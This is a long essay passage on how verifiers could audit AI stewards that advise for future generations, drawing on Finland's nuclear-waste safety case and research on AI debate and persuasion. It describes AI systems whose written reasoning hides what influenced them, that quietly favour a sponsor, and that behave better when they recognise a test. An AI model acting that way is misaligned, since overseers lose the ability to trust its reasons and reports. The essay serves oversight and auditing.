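Shareholders seemed not to care how well companies explained their departures from the code. This is odd, because these companies' share returns differed significantly with the quality of their explanations, so investors could have profited from reading them. Better explanations may not have caused better returns, since well-run companies probably also write better reports. But if people with their own money at stake don't read the reasons, an advocate for people in 2120 can't assume that anyone will read its reasons closely.

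The explanations may have improved since. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues already saw more specific ones after 2001. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British regulator in charge of the code, still found unexplained departures and stock phrases in an annual review reported in FM magazine's *UK FRC*. But in its latest review of 100 companies, the FRC (2025) described explanations as increasingly clear and specific. According to GRC Report's *Financial Reporting Council Review Points to More Transparent UK Governance Reporting* (2025), 25 companies had departed from a provision, and many of them described their safeguards and how long the departure would last. Twenty-five companies is a small group, and the regulator has an interest in finding that its code works.

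Shrives and Brennan (2015), in *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, point out that no regulation sets out what an explanation must contain. A parliament could easily be stricter with an advocate by requiring it to state, for each recommendation, the facts the recommendation depends on and a date by which somebody can check them. The advocate who relied on the upstream dam would then have to write that it expected construction to start by, say, 2032.

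### A safety case for 100,000 years

The people who bury nuclear waste have to justify a much longer prediction, and they do it in a document called a safety case. Posiva's *Interim Summary Report* (2010) describes this as a compilation of evidence, analyses and arguments that supports the safety of a repository, with a statement of how confident experts are in it. Posiva, a company owned by two Finnish power producers, has a repository called Onkalo more than 400 metres down in the bedrock of the island of Olkiluoto. It plans to seal spent fuel in canisters of copper and iron, surround them with clay that swells when wet, and fill the tunnels. The Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, assessed safety over at least 100,000 years and up to a million, according to Nuclear News' *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026).

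The safety case begins with claims specific enough to be wrong. Finnish rules require that, for at least several thousand years after closure, the people most exposed to the repository receive less than 0.1 millisieverts of radiation from it a year, far less than people get from natural sources. This dose limit applies only for as long as human exposure can be assessed reliably, because so little is known about people in the distant future. For later periods, the rules instead limit how much radioactive material may escape. Posiva calculated doses for the first 10,000 years and releases after that.

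The evidence comes from tests that people can repeat. Posiva dug an underground research facility at the site to study the rock and manufactured trial canisters. It also worked with its Swedish counterpart in a laboratory beneath Äspö, Sweden, to test how to install the canisters and clay.

Posiva then had to show what would happen if things went wrong. In its main scenario, one or a few canisters have a manufacturing defect from the start, while the other barriers work as planned. STUK (2015) reports that the highest long-term releases in this scenario and its variants were about 10,000 times below the limits. When Posiva assumed that the barriers had weakened, the highest releases were still about 1,000 times below the limits.

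Rarer events could cause higher doses. If the rock shifted and cut through a canister 200 years after closure, the most exposed people could receive about 3 millisieverts a year, 30 times the limit. The rules allow Posiva to weight such a dose by its probability, so a dose of 3 millisieverts with a probability of 1% would count as 0.03. Posiva calculated an expected dose below the limit of 0.1. Weighting by probability is a reasonable way to compare risks, but it would not reduce the dose people received if the rock did move.

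Finnish rules also require an analysis of what would happen if somebody unknowingly drilled into a waste canister, and they assume this could happen as early as 200 years after closure. Posiva analysed drilling only after 1,000 years and used a probability of one in ten million. It acknowledged that hitting a canister could cause considerable radiation doses, but thought this very unlikely. STUK accepted the analysis and asked for nothing more at that stage. The probability is one of the weaker parts of the argument because it depends on where people will drill and what they will remember, as well as on the rock.

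### How the regulator tested the argument

The company that wants the licence writes the safety case, so the regulator's criticism is as important as the document itself. In 2015 STUK concluded that Posiva could build the repository safely, but it also listed what was missing. Most of Posiva's targets for the barriers had no measurable criterion, and the company had not clearly explained how it chose them. STUK wrote that this made it hard to judge whether the targets were justified. Posiva had also not yet shown that it could install the components as required, and its model of how radioactive material would reach people through water, soil and food was not fully transparent.

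STUK told Posiva to examine a wider range of failures before applying for an operating licence. Naming the weak points gave the next reviewers a list to check, which is more useful than a general statement that the future is uncertain.

STUK also commissioned independent calculations, which did not differ significantly from Posiva's. This is good evidence that Posiva had calculated correctly. But the calculations used cases that Posiva had prepared, so they couldn't reveal a danger that Posiva had left out. To find such a danger, a regulator needs people who will question the choice of cases. STUK had a group of geoscientists, including specialists in subjects such as earthquakes, groundwater in fractured rock and ice ages, review the work and discuss their findings with Posiva in workshops. For Sweden's planned repository, the government asked the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) to choose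 reviewers, and it chose ten international specialists who had no conflict of interest with the Swedish waste company.

Posiva applied for its operating licence at the end of 2021. The ministry first asked STUK for an opinion by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline in stages to June 2026. World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review* attributes the delays to gaps in the documents and changes to the plant. STUK had also found uncertainties whose effect on long-term safety still needed analysis.

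STUK finally gave a favourable opinion on 4 August 2026. *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle* (2026) puts the work by STUK's staff and outside experts since 2000 at more than 250 person-years, or nearly ten people working full time for 26 years. Few offices for future generations could pay for that much work.

The Finnish government granted the licence in October, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva can't bury fuel until STUK completes a final inspection. It must also update the long-term safety argument within ten years, when it will have more practical experience. Operations should last until the 2120s, after which the state takes over responsibility for the fuel. Posiva must keep the essential data available to the state, so a verifier in 2126 should be able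 to find out what Posiva assumed a century earlier.

The public had less influence on the licensing process than the specialists did. The Finnish economics ministry, TEM (2026), says that citizens and organisations could comment on the application in 2022. But Vehmas, Luukkanen and colleagues write that public participation has not been very active and that various social scientists have considered it ineffective. This may not matter much in a dispute about how fast copper corrodes, but it matters more when people disagree about which risks are acceptable.

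### Why future people are harder than rock

STUK's approval of Onkalo shows that a long-range claim can be specific enough for outsiders to challenge each part of it. The approval doesn't prove that Posiva is right, because nobody alive today will see whether Onkalo holds for 100,000 years. Whether an advocate for future generations could make a claim that specific depends on what the claim is about.

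Posiva avoided most of the difficulty by assuming, as Finnish rules allow for its main dose calculation, that the type of climate and people's habits, diets and bodies will stay as they are today. The most exposed people in the calculation are a family or small village living off the land near the repository. This makes more sense as a cautious assumption than as a forecast of life in 10,000 years, because people who drink from a local well and eat local food will generally absorb more of any leaked material than people who import both. If the repository is safe for the villagers, it is probably safe for anyone who depends less on local food and water.

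This works because everyone agrees that more radiation from the repository is worse, whoever receives it, so an engineer knows which assumptions are cautious. The reservoir is different, because an assumption that protects people who need water may be reckless towards people who need farmland. If the advocate assumes that people in 2120 will badly need water, the cautious choice is to keep the valley flooded, but if it assumes that they will badly need farmland, the cautious choice is never to flood it.

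An advocate could still write a safety case for part of its advice. It could claim that the outlets will preserve at least half of the storage until 2120, support this with surveys of similar dams, and test it against heavier storms, jammed gates and a century of poor maintenance. Outside engineers could review each step. But a laboratory can't test what people will want from the valley, and reviewers couldn't check that part of the case as they would an engineering claim.

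### When an AI writes the argument

STUK was able to spend years checking, but most verifiers will have to read an argument and decide whether they believe it. That is a problem if an AI steward is very good at persuading people.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI systems and humans persuade people in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and then rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, had an average of eight hours of paid preparation and a say in the choice of topics. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters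 did. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the quantity of information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human length and speed, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Hackenburg and colleagues take this to suggest that claims persuade people whether or not they are true. This evidence is indirect because it compares averages for a few groups rather than people's reactions to individual claims.

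The AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). Professional verifiers might resist persuasion better than members of the public, but that is not a safe assumption.

These experiments show that a verifier's feeling of being convinced is poor evidence that an argument is sound. They don't show that people fell for bad arguments, because the proposals were political opinions without a correct answer. If a steward's 40-page case for the outlets seems more convincing than an engineer's two-page case against them, much of the difference may come from the number of points. A parliament could limit both sides to the same length and number of claims. That should reduce the steward's advantage, though Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether it would make judgements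 more accurate.

A delay between hearing the steward and voting might also help, because the committee would be less influenced by the steward by then. When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But people forget good arguments too, so the committee should reread the evidence before it votes.

### Two AI systems before one judge

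A verifier could also give the steward an opponent. In a method called debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which answer is right. Each debater is meant to expose the other's mistakes, including ones the judge would have missed. For the reservoir, one system could argue for the outlets and the other against them.

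Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single AI system that argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 with human and AI judges. Judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent would have good reason to point out.

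Debate's advantage over a single adviser depends on how often that adviser is wrong. If the adviser defends the wrong answer in half the cases, a judge who simply believes it will be right 50% of the time. If debate would raise that to 80%, debate is much better. But if the adviser were right in 95% of cases, the judge would do better to believe it without a debate. Nobody knows whether a steward advising on 2120 would be right closer to 50% or 95% of the time, which is a reason to include an opponent.

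Recent results also differ by judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested human and AI judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries that required expert knowledge. The researchers recorded the judges' prior beliefs, because a judge who already knows the answer will be right after any debate. Debate improved people's judgements, especially when they were less confident. Weaker AI models showed no comparable gains in most settings and sometimes became less accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result in its title. It also cites an earlier experiment in which a two-turn debate did not help people answer hard reading questions, so a very short exchange may not be enough.

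A parliament that wanted to use debate should therefore keep human judges, at least until someone shows that a particular AI judge becomes more accurate by listening to debates. The researchers could also count correct judgements because they knew the answers. A debate about silt is fairly close to those experiments, since the judge can look up surveys that one side has misquoted. But a debate about whether people in 2120 would prefer water to farmland has no hidden fact for an opponent to reveal, so the better debater may win simply by debating better.

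### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A steward may also give reasons that had little to do with its decision. Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

A common test of whether a model's reasoning is faithful is to put a hint in the question. If the hint changes the model's answer, the reasoning should mention it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, published such a test in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). According to the summary in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), models revealed that they had used a hint in only 1–20% of cases. This range roughly summarises tests with several kinds of hint, but even 20% would be low for someone relying on the reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer.

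According to the same summary, Young (2026) later tested 12 models that anyone can download and found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's faithfulness better than size did. These numbers don't show that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026, because researchers measure faithfulness in different ways. *Lie to Me* (2026), another study of reasoning models, cites a paper on this problem titled *Measuring faithfulness depends on how you measure*.

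*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also reports research in which training that rewarded models only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points while accuracy stayed the same. Other researchers found that models had settled on an answer before they wrote the reasoning for it. A model's written reasoning is therefore not a dependable record of how it decided, but it can still reveal a problem. If a steward wrote about its owner's profits, an auditor would have good reason to investigate.

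A steward's silence about an influence is much weaker evidence than an admission of it. Suppose the owner's profits influence 10 of a steward's 100 recommendations, and the steward's reasoning mentions them in 20% of those cases and in no others. An auditor who reads all the reasoning will find two of the biased recommendations, but eight of the remaining 98 (8.2%) will also be biased. If the steward mentioned the influence 90% of the time, only one of the remaining 91 (1.1%) would be biased. Nobody could be sure how often a real steward mentions such influences, because a model that admits to using a hint in an experiment may not be as open about its owner.

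### A sound argument from a disloyal steward

Unfaithful reasoning doesn't make an argument wrong. STUK didn't need to know what Posiva's managers really thought. The company belongs to the power producers whose fuel it will bury, and it wanted its licence, but outside experts could repeat its calculations. A verifier can likewise judge an AI steward's case for the outlets by checking the surveys, the costs and the discount rate, even if the steward wrote the case after deciding for some other reason.

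This makes reasoned justification more robust than it first appears, at least for claims that somebody can check. But a verifier who finds an argument good still can't tell whether the steward is loyal to the people of 2120, because a disloyal steward can also give excellent arguments if it chooses which ones to make.

Suppose a steward examines 40 old reservoirs and recommends outlets for five of them. Engineers check the recommendations and find them all sound. They might not notice that the steward's owner would supply the equipment for all five, or that ten other reservoirs needed outlets more urgently. The steward's advice would be biased by what it left out, even though every reason it published was true.

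The verifier would have to look beyond the five arguments to find it. The steward could be required to rank all 40 reservoirs by the same published criteria, so that engineers could check some of the ones it passed over. As in the loan experiment, they could also change a single detail, in this case the equipment supplier, and see whether the ranking changed.

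## Tests of AI systems as representatives of people who cannot check them

Evaluators can run several tests on an AI steward that nobody could run on a human commissioner, such as changing the supplier in its file. But most of the evidence so far comes from AI systems that represent living people and from experiments in which people play citizens of the future.

### From "AI Voice" to AI delegates

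Scheuermann and Aristidou use the term "AI Voice" for the output of an AI system that speaks for those who go unheard, such as future people or wildlife. They describe four roles for such a system. A facilitator only organises the discussion, for example by reserving time on the agenda for the concerns of future people. A consultant gives advice but has no vote. An optimizer makes decisions without joining the debate, for example by dividing conservation money according to fixed criteria. A collaborator argues and votes. An AI steward that advised a ministry on a reservoir would be a consultant.

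The article calls for stakeholders and experts to check the system's output for bias and to decide which of these roles it should have. Biologists on such a panel could catch a false claim about fish, but everyone on it would be alive today. The article does not test any of the roles it proposes.

Researchers have tested AI delegates for living people. *Habermolt* describes a public platform where an AI agent interviews its user, saves what it learns, and then joins discussions by itself. The agent writes an opinion for the user and ranks statements the group might agree on. The platform had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions when the paper appeared.

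Users could correct anything their agent had written, and a weekly email showed them the action most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform had ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked at what their agents wrote.

The agents seem to have needed correcting. Opinions that agents wrote by themselves were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions written after an interview on the topic (0.649). This comparison includes only 33 interview-based opinions, and people who sit through an interview may have more unusual views anyway. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Agents that knew more about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and Duys conclude from their work on the platform, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, that an agent whose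 users never correct it comes to reflect the company that built the underlying model. An agent speaking today for people in 2120 would have no users who could correct it.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked people directly what they thought of their agents. In their main experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. They joined a discussion with four AI agents, sent an agent to speak for them, or gave their views to a single AI system that decided alone. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when they sent an agent and 6.1 when the single system decided.

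The participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, although one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." Both judgements count as evidence because the participants knew what they had wanted their agents to say.

Before involving real people, Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions in which AI models also played the citizens whom the agents represented. The simulated citizens were so easy to please that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers got lasting disagreement only when they switched to dividing a budget, where more money for one priority means less for another. If a verifier simulated a thousand people from 2120 and they all approved of the steward's advice, that might only mean that simulated people approve of most things.

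### Living people have the answers

Other researchers also rely on living people to check their systems. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes a study in which an AI system wrote a small set of statements to represent people's views on abortion policy. 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali still want to keep such systems out of formal democratic decisions, partly because a fair procedure has a value that accurate predictions can't replace.

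*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) uses a stricter test, in which an agent represents someone well if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with that person present. The researchers used a mathematical model of people's preferences to score the agents, but acknowledge that human checks would be a great improvement.

A verifier can also use old survey answers. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) recreates a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea, in which citizens answered surveys before and after discussing an issue. The researchers built AI agents to match the participants, put them through the same process and compared their answers with the real ones at each stage. They found that three properties are separate: whether the discussion looks good, whether the agents' views match the population's, and whether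 the agents change their minds because of what others say. A transcript in which simulated citizens of 2120 argue thoughtfully is therefore poor evidence that real ones would agree with them.

Researchers cannot make such a comparison for people living in 2120, who have not yet answered any surveys. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) goes further and argues that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Applied strictly, this rule would forbid simulating unborn people at all. A parliament could let living people take part on their behalf, but it would then be relying on stand-ins again.

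An AI agent that acts for someone who has died is the closest design to an advocate whose client cannot respond. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026), a living person tells an AI interviewer what an agent should do after their death, what money it can use and what it must not do. One participant wanted the agent to keep improving their photographs on social media forever. After the interview, people can test their agent by talking to it, watching it deal with a grieving relative or an impostor, and rewriting any instructions that fail.

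The project is a speculative design, so its website only drafts and simulates these wills. Someone who writes one can still test how their agent would behave forty years after their death, which the unborn cannot do with their representatives.

### People who play the future

In an approach called Future Design, some Japanese researchers ask living people to take the role of future people. Its best-known experiment is a game in *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016). A group of three students could share either 3,600 or 2,700 yen. The next group then faced the same choice, but both sums were 900 yen lower if the previous group had taken the larger one. In some chains of groups, one of the three students had to negotiate on behalf of later groups.

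With such a representative, 60% of groups (21 of 35) took the smaller sum, compared with 28% (7 of 25) without one. The groups formed only 12 chains, and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the groups were not fully independent.

The result is still impressive, because the representatives were paid out of their own group's money and so lost money by doing their job well. It gives modest support to Thompson's hope that a role can change how its holder acts. But everyone knew that the later groups wanted more yen and exactly how much each choice would cost them. The game therefore tests whether a representative can persuade people to make a sacrifice, but not whether they can work out what would help the people they represent, which an advocate for people in 2120 would also have to do.

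Later studies find that imagining the future sometimes changes people's choices. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021), people playing a single-player version of the game first imagined belonging to the next generation and then decided as themselves. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made them 15.8% more likely to choose the sustainable option. Its own survey of 950 people in Taiwan found that imagining future generations raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11%. But respondents received the same voucher whatever they answered, and they did not have to pay the tax they chose.

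The method doesn't always work. Kuo and colleagues cite a study in Bangladesh in which it had a significant effect in the countryside but little effect in the city, and another in which it did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

AI can also play the future person. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from someone in the future, or a similar letter written as if by their own future child. Both letters made parents feel more concern for future generations, but neither detectably changed their support for climate policies or their donations. At a workshop described in EU Policy Lab's *Many futures, many voices* (2026), participants talked with "young EU citizens" from 2040. Such a conversation may help officials think about 2040, but they cannot check it against a real citizen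 from that year.

The magazine article *Future Design* asks whether people in a ministry run by imaginary future generations would act in future people's interests. It answers that participants in an experiment came to see themselves as future people. That describes how the role felt to them, but someone can feel like a citizen of 2120 and still be wrong about what that citizen will need.

### Asking the same question 200 times

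A verifier can measure how stable an AI steward's advice is by giving the steward the same file 200 times, with no memory of earlier runs. If the steward recommends sediment outlets 198 times, its advice is at least consistent. If it recommends them 110 times, the ministry's decision depended largely on which run the ministry happened to receive. The ministry couldn't have known this from a single report, which might have sounded confident.

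The verifier can also vary details that shouldn't matter. Anthis and colleagues did this in 5,947 discussions between AI agents, randomly changing how the agents argued, when they spoke and which AI model each used. They measured how close the final budget came to what each agent's imaginary client wanted. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative, stated their demands in numbers or spoke later. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on four other models, and those based on Mistral Large had the least. Telling agents to be more analytical made no significant difference.

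These effects are a concern for anyone considering giving a steward a place on a planning board. If the board approves the outlets whenever the steward speaks last and rejects them whenever it speaks first, the decision depends mainly on the speaking order and little on the silt.

Rerunning a decision is less useful for finding rare failures. If a steward gives disloyal advice in one run out of 100, the chance that 200 runs all look fine is about 13%. If it does so in one run out of 1,000, the chance is about 82%. Identical answers from 200 runs also shouldn't be counted as 200 independent opinions, because the same model produced them all and would repeat the same mistake each time.

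### Two files that differ only in who gains

A verifier can test whom a steward's advice favours by giving the steward pairs of files that are identical except for one detail. This test has two useful versions, and a loyal steward should respond to them differently.

In a supplier pair, both files describe the same outlets at the same price. In one file, the steward's sponsor (the organisation that owns or pays for the steward) would supply the gates, and in the other an unrelated company would. A loyal steward should give the same advice on both.

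In a beneficiary pair, a change to the dam saves 20 million in both files, but the money goes to the sponsor in one and to people who use the water after 2080 in the other. A loyal steward should give different advice in the two cases, because its mandate is to serve the later users. A steward that rated both plans equally would not be favouring its sponsor, but it would be failing to carry out that mandate.

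A verifier needs many pairs, because advice also varies by chance. Suppose a steward gives the same advice on both files in 360 of 400 supplier pairs. In 30 of the other 40 pairs, it recommends the outlets only when the sponsor supplies them, and in 10 only when the other company does. If the supplier's identity had no effect on the advice, a split at least this favourable to the sponsor would occur in only about one in 1,000 such tests. But a verifier who tried just one pair would have had a 90% chance of seeing no difference.

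The files must differ in only one respect. If the sponsor's gates are known to jam, for example, a steward has a good reason to prefer another supplier. The files should also look like ordinary work, because a system that recognises a test may behave better during it.

Even a well-designed pair can reveal only the kind of favouritism that the verifier thought to test. If the sponsor makes no gates but owns land that the reservoir would make more valuable, supplier pairs will not detect favouritism towards its interest as a landowner. Verifiers would therefore need a complete register of the sponsor's interests, like those some parliaments keep for their members. The pairs also test loyalty rather than knowledge, so a steward that passes may still know very little about rivers.

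### What would the steward have advised in 1929?

Verifiers can test an AI system's competence on old decisions whose results are now known. They could give it the plans for a dam as they stood in 1929, ask whether to add outlets, and compare its advice with later surveys of the silt. The people who use that water today were a future generation in 1929, so they can say how well the decision has served them.

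The test works only if the result isn't in the system's training data, and ordinary AI models are trained on a great deal of text about the 20th century. Some researchers have therefore trained models only on text from before a certain date. The Ranke-4B models have several cut-off dates, including 1913 and 1929, while the ChronoGPT series has yearly cut-offs that start in 1999. Ranke-4B allows tests over about a century, and ChronoGPT over about 25 years.

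Later knowledge can still leak into the model. A library may have the wrong date for a book, or a scan of a 1920s report may include a preface from the 1970s. Developers who teach the model to answer questions may also pass on what they know about later events. Even the wording of a question can leak information, since asking about silt in a particular dam suggests that silt became important there. A verifier can look for leaks by asking the model about later events, or by checking whether it does suspiciously better on famous dams than on obscure ones.

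A more basic problem is that the verifier is testing a different system from the one in office. The date-limited models are small, and a ministry would want something much more capable. Tests on the small models might show that a way of training or instructing a steward works, but they wouldn't show that the steward in office gives good advice. The verifier could instead give the current steward an old file with the names changed, but the steward might still recognise the dam.

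There are also few independent cases. If a model gives the right advice on 8 of 10 dams, coin tosses would do at least as well about 5% of the time. The evidence is even weaker if the same engineers built all ten dams on two rivers. For each dam, the verifier also has to estimate how the unbuilt design would have done, based on similar dams elsewhere.

Values may have changed as well. If most writers before 1929 considered marshes wasteland, a model trained on their books will probably recommend draining a marsh, which many people today would consider a mistake. *Artificial Utopia* (2025) raises doubts about how well AI systems trained on the text of particular contemporary cultures can represent changes in values. A steward trained on today's text could make the same kind of mistake about 2120, and verifiers who share today's values would probably not notice.

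### Who can change the steward

All these tests apply only to the version of the steward that the verifier tested. Hungary's government needed a new constitution to demote its commissioner, but a company could change an AI steward overnight without changing its name.

| Change | Who could make it | What would help reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The company that built the model | A digital fingerprint of the approved model, held by the auditor |
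| New instructions | The ministry or company that runs the steward | A dated log of every instruction, with a copy outside the ministry |
| Selective evidence | The officials who prepare its files | A list of everything the steward received, for comparison with the ministry's archive |
| Altered memory | Whoever stores its past work | Linked records in which nobody can secretly change an old entry |
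| Replacement | Whoever pays for it | A public register of versions, and a repeat of earlier tests |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the code. Hu and Long use such codes to link the records of an agent's memory. Each new record includes the previous record's code, so anyone who deletes an old record breaks the chain. They also propose running the agent on sealed hardware that can prove which program it used.

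These records can show that somebody changed the steward, but not how the change affects its advice. Hu and Long let an agent move to newer AI models while its original instructions stay fixed, and they admit they haven't solved the problem that a new model may interpret those instructions differently. An auditor could check for this by rerunning the same 500 old files after each update. If the old version chose the more sustainable plan in 300 of them and the new version chose it in 240, the drop wouldn't show which version was right, but the auditor should find out why it happened before the ministry uses the new version.

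A parliament could also share control of the steward's instructions by requiring any two of three bodies, such as a parliamentary committee, the national auditor and a court, to approve each change. This would stop a minister from rewriting the instructions alone, but it would offer little protection if one party had chosen the people in charge of all three bodies.

Making a steward that nobody can change is also risky. Hu and Long recall that Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. A perfectly obedient agent would have burned them, but Brod refused, which is why people can read *The Trial*. A steward locked into its 2026 instructions might keep defending reservoirs long after people had found a better way to store water. It seems better to allow changes but publish them in advance and repeat the tests before they take effect.

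### A full assessment of the reservoir steward

Suppose an AI steward sponsored by a company that makes gates for sediment outlets recommends spending 20 million on outlets for the reservoir. The steward predicts that they will cut the yearly loss of storage from 1% to 0.5%, and the ministry builds them.

A leading indicator can test that prediction, though not immediately. After three years, the reservoir should have 98.5% of its storage if the steward is right and 97% if the outlets do nothing. If the surveys are accurate only to within 2 percentage points, that difference is too small to detect. By year 10 the figures are 95% and 90%, and the difference should be clear.

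A result of 95% would be good evidence that the steward had understood the river, if the decade was not unusually dry and nobody had dredged the reservoir. It would not show that the ministry needed the steward's advice to build the outlets. A result of 90% would not necessarily mean the steward was wrong, because the operators may never have opened the gates. By then the company will probably have replaced the steward several times, so the parliament needs to decide in advance who will answer for a bad forecast.

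Process standards offer an earlier check. The steward had to obtain an independent study of the silt, and its log shows that it did. Because the steward is software, an auditor can also test whether the study made any difference, which would be hard to find out with a human advocate. The auditor replaces the study with one that finds only a tenth as much silt, so that the reservoir would take 1,000 years to fill. If the steward still recommends the outlets in 195 of 200 runs, it probably isn't taking the study into account. If it changes its advice, it is using the evidence, but the auditor still doesn't know whether the original study was correct.

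The auditor can test the steward's stated reasons in a similar way. Suppose the steward's only argument for the outlets is that they will save later generations the 100 million cost of removing the dam in year 100. That saving is worth 20 million today at a discount rate of about 1.6% a year. The steward should recommend the outlets at a rate of 1.5%, when the saving is worth about 23 million, but not at 1.8%, when it is worth about 17 million.

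If the steward recommends them at both discount rates, its advice depends on something other than its published reason. It may have left out another good reason, or it may be favoring its sponsor's gates. If the advice changes at the right point, the stated reason probably influences it. The test doesn't show which discount rate is fair to people in 2120.

Supplier pairs can then test whether the steward favours its sponsor. If it recommends the outlets in 190 of 200 runs when its sponsor supplies the gates, but in only 120 when another company does, the parliament has strong evidence of favouritism and should stop relying on the steward for such decisions. The outlets might still be a good idea, so engineers should assess them independently. If the two numbers are about the same, the verifier can rule out a large bias towards this supplier in this decision, but the steward may still have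 favoured its sponsor when it chose which reservoirs to examine.

A steward could pass every one of these tests and still be wrong about whether people in 2120 will want a reservoir in that valley. The verifier can at least check how much the advice depends on that prediction by running the file again and telling the steward to assume that people in 2120 will need farmland more than water. If the steward then advises against flooding the valley, the parliament has to decide which assumption to use.
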